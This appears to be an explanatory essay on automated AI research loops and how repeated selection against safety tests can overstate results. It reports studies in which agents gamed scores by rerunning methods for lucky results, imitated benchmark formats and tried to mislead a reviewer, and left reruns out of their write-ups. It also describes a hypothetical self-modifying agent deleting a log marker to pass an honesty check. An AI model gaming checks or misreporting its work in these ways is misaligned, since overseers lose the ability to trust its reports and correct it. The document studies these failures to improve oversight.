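In one typical task, the AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a script that trains a small language model with 124 million weights and asked them to make the model reach a fixed error on validation text in as few training steps as possible. The agents knew that a better method existed but had to find it themselves. The starting script needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claim to the public record is 2,600. Most of the winning changes adjust the optimizer, for example by keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the weights near the end of training.

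A very simple search can work well. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A greedy agent, which always builds on its best version so far, nearly matched the best agent, which explored a branching tree of changes. Both did much better than the other four. Greedy search tended to work better when there were many improvements to find, and broader searches when there were few.

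### More trials or more rounds

If a developer uses agents to train a thousand times as many candidates in parallel, that adds log2 1,000, or about ten bits of selection. If the developer instead runs a thousand more rounds in sequence, and each pass-or-fail result shapes the next candidate, the extra selection can reach a thousand bits. Using exact scores instead of pass-or-fail results could allow even more.

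Real searches will usually yield far fewer than a thousand bits, because most changes fail and an expected failure carries little information. If an agent's proposals never got better, its best score would rise only seven or eight times in 1,000 tries. If the test reports only whether each model set a new record, and seven do, there are about 1.4 × 10^15 possible sequences of results, which is 50 bits. The developer would then need about 7,700 test tasks to keep scores accurate to within 5 percentage points, compared with 139,000 if any sequence of passes and failures were possible.

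The ten bits from parallel trials matter most for rare candidates. With 20,000 candidates instead of 20, the highest possible chance of releasing a model with a one-in-a-million flaw rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In the August 2026 Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the automated loop to safety tests. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten faults out of open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

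For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. In each round, an agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted the code to a monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The results went to a shared leaderboard and forum, where each could influence what all five agents tried next.

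The agents had three to five target benchmarks for each fault. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three different ways. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and saw their scores on each, but never saw the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

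| Fault | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

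These scores are somewhat inflated, as the paper acknowledges, because each is the highest of many noisy results. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would exceed their true performance by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

Two further checks suggest that much of the improvement was real. For each fault, the researchers kept one benchmark secret, using the operating system to block the agents from reading it. The leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. For each fault, the researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the secret benchmark and ran Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, on the resulting model. The researchers note that this choice turned the secret benchmark into validation data and left Petri as the only real test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every Petri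 comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test, because a method could lose most of its measured gain and still pass. The variety of targets also seems to have mattered, since agents that worked on only one benchmark found improvements that did not generalize.

In another experiment, covering two faults, the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the target benchmarks. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. A developer could not have predicted either result from the target scores alone.

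The agents also outperformed people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see their scores and revise, while the agents could do so more than a hundred times for most faults. Giving agents a human idea to start from made little difference to their final scores, which suggests the feedback mattered more than the starting point. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

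Chen and colleagues also tried the loop on a much more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected data that made the model noticeably more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. But the loop was optimizing for the Petri score this time, so the 65% is a validation score.

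### When agents game the score

A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods in the main study, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. They found cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

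The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer, and could miss the same things in both roles. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent optimizing harder for its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

One reason reused tests have misled people so little is that most changes are too coarse to target a particular test. The ten cases of imitation weaken this reason, because an agent that writes thousands of training examples can aim them at a benchmark's style without having seen any of the benchmark's questions.

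### Why short descriptions limit overfitting

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest why agents' scores can hold up after hundreds of rounds. Successful training methods may be simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a particular test.

Suppose one agent searches for a good method using validation data, then sends a message of at most *B* tokens to a second agent. The second agent trains a model from the message and the training data alone. If there are *V* possible tokens, there are at most *V*^(*B*+1) possible messages, so the validation data can influence the second model only by determining which of them it receives. The argument for pass-or-fail histories applies here too, with messages in place of histories. With *n* validation examples and a score between 0 and 1, the second model's validation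 score is off by at most

√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 32-token message, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, it is about 20. The formula is loose because it counts every string of gibberish as a possible message, and the researchers treat the number of tokens as a rough guide to complexity.

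They tested the idea with Claude agents on eight tasks, including classifying images and training a language model. An explorer agent ran for up to several hundred rounds and saw its exact validation scores. Each time it reached a new best score, another agent summarized its method in 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result without the explorer's code, its records or any validation data. With 32-token summaries, the fresh agent matched or beat the explorer, allowing a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases.

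In the language-model task, the explorer's method involved about 30 unusual settings, yet a 16-token message was enough for fresh agents to reproduce its performance. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the message no longer included the batch size and some other settings. With no message, fresh agents did only about as well as an explorer's first attempt, so the messages contained useful information.

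In a second experiment, explorers learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well on data kept out of the search as explorers that saw exact scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, this method guaranteed that scores on the five classification tasks were accurate to within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The measured gaps were at most 1.9 points.

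Bertran and colleagues then made overfitting easy. They let explorers read the validation examples, told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs, and made memorizing more rewarding in several tasks. Some explorers trained directly on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data kept out of the search. Fresh agents given 128-token messages failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. A developer could therefore use failed reproduction as a warning sign of overfitting.

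This evidence concerns whether a score overstates performance on similar questions. It does not rule out a bad disposition that comes from a simple recipe. The reward that led the imaginary coding agent to edit its tests can be stated in a few words. A fresh developer who used that reward could get the same agent with the same high score, because editing the tests also works on new tasks that have the same loophole.

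### Validation gaps in machine-learning competitions

MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions, also shows how much agents' validation scores can mislead them. Agents use these scores to guide their search, and a hidden test decides whether their final submission earns a medal. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its hidden test score, instead of its validation score, raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and partly to using the same validation data for the search and the final choice. Programming errors can also inflate validation scores.

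Overfitting probably lowers agents' scores by less than that gap of 9 to 13 points. Choosing submissions by their test scores favors ones that got lucky on the test, so a method that doesn't use test scores couldn't recover the full gap. Agents have also kept improving despite the gap. ML-Master, a 2025 agent, won medals in 29.3% of the competitions, and *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% for a newer agent with 48 hours per task.

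Bertran and colleagues found much smaller gaps when a separate program held the validation data and calculated the scores. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers shouldn't let agents report their own scores.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the loop to the agents themselves. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some as parents, has them modify their own code, tests the new versions, and adds some to the archive while discarding the rest. The agents can't modify the process that picks parents and maintains the archive.

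Such a search can defeat a check without fixing the fault. Suppose agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they never ran, and a checker catches them by looking for a certain marker in their logs. An agent might pass the check because it has become more honest, or because an edit to its code removed the marker. If deleting a line is easier than making an agent honest, the search will probably find the deletion first, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. Developers can prevent this particular failure by keeping the logging and the checker in code that the agents can't change.

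Later systems look further ahead when choosing what to keep. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole branch of related agents. If the agents in one branch had found a way around a faulty check, they would all score well, and the search would explore that branch more.

A good score on new tasks may not reveal this kind of gaming, so researchers sometimes test for it separately. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests for it with KernelBench, which measures how fast a piece of graphics-chip code runs on a fixed input. An agent can exploit this with code that looks fast on that input but breaks or slows down under other conditions.

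### How much research agents do now

Agents are much better at improving a given score than at inventing new methods. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human advance in training language models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither had seen the paper that introduced the method.

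Sol's method made training slower. It achieved 15% of the human method's gain in the same training time, and it seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A developer who trusted the write-ups would have thought the agents had made a discovery when they had selected lucky runs.

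Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the method without crediting it. Agents therefore still seem to have difficulty carrying out good ideas, as well as coming up with them.

Companies nevertheless use agents for a growing share of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one OpenAI model post-training another, and also reports a June statement from Anthropic that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That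 figure is hard to reconcile with the 26% estimate unless the two measure different things, such as individual decisions and whole projects.

METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) summarizes the main estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*: Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

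Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has.

Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind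 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the effect is recent, but neither includes enough detail to tell.

None of these figures measures selection. A company could double its pace by fixing bugs faster, without safety-testing any more candidates, or keep the same pace while agents tried hundreds of training recipes against the same audit. To estimate the growth of selection, outsiders would need to know how many safety-test results influenced later candidates and how much detail each result revealed.

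### Using agents to limit selection

That count is easier to get for agents than for people, because software can record every run an agent starts. A complete log would show how many failures came before a pass, and whether the winner was a new method or the fifth run of an old one. The log has to come from the system that runs the experiments, because the agents in Epoch AI's test left important reruns out of their own write-ups.

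Strict rules are also easier to enforce on agents. In Anthropic's study, each agent had to finish its short paper before it saw any result, and the software then locked the text. This works like preregistration, because the agent can't change its account of the method to suit the score. The evaluator also scored code only if it hadn't changed since the monitor approved it. Developers can start a new agent with no memory of earlier results, which they can't do with a colleague.

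Protecting a test by limiting its feedback may reduce agents' performance only a little. Bertran and colleagues' explorers did just as well with one bit of feedback per model as with exact scores, and Sun and colleagues' agents did well when they learned only which changes a test had accepted. Both studies tested skill, however, and an agent trying to fix a safety fault may need to read the failures to understand them.

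Agents could also write replacement tests. Under the worst-case formula, each extra pass-or-fail answer requires about 139 more test tasks to keep scores accurate to within 5 points. Writing that many after every round would exhaust a human team, but agents could do it easily. The new tasks could still all miss the same faults, especially when one model writes the tests, proposes the training methods and reviews the results. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test that models find hard to recognize. They also warn that some faults are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, and that faults that appear only over days of work will be slow to test.

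Short training runs could also help measure how common rare dispositions are. Finding a one-in-a-thousand type would take roughly 3,000 runs. At 30 minutes each, as in Anthropic's study, training would use 1,500 GPU hours, half of what Epoch AI gave each of its agents. The developer would still have to test every model's behavior outside the usual tests, and shouldn't release the top scorer, which might be the rare type.
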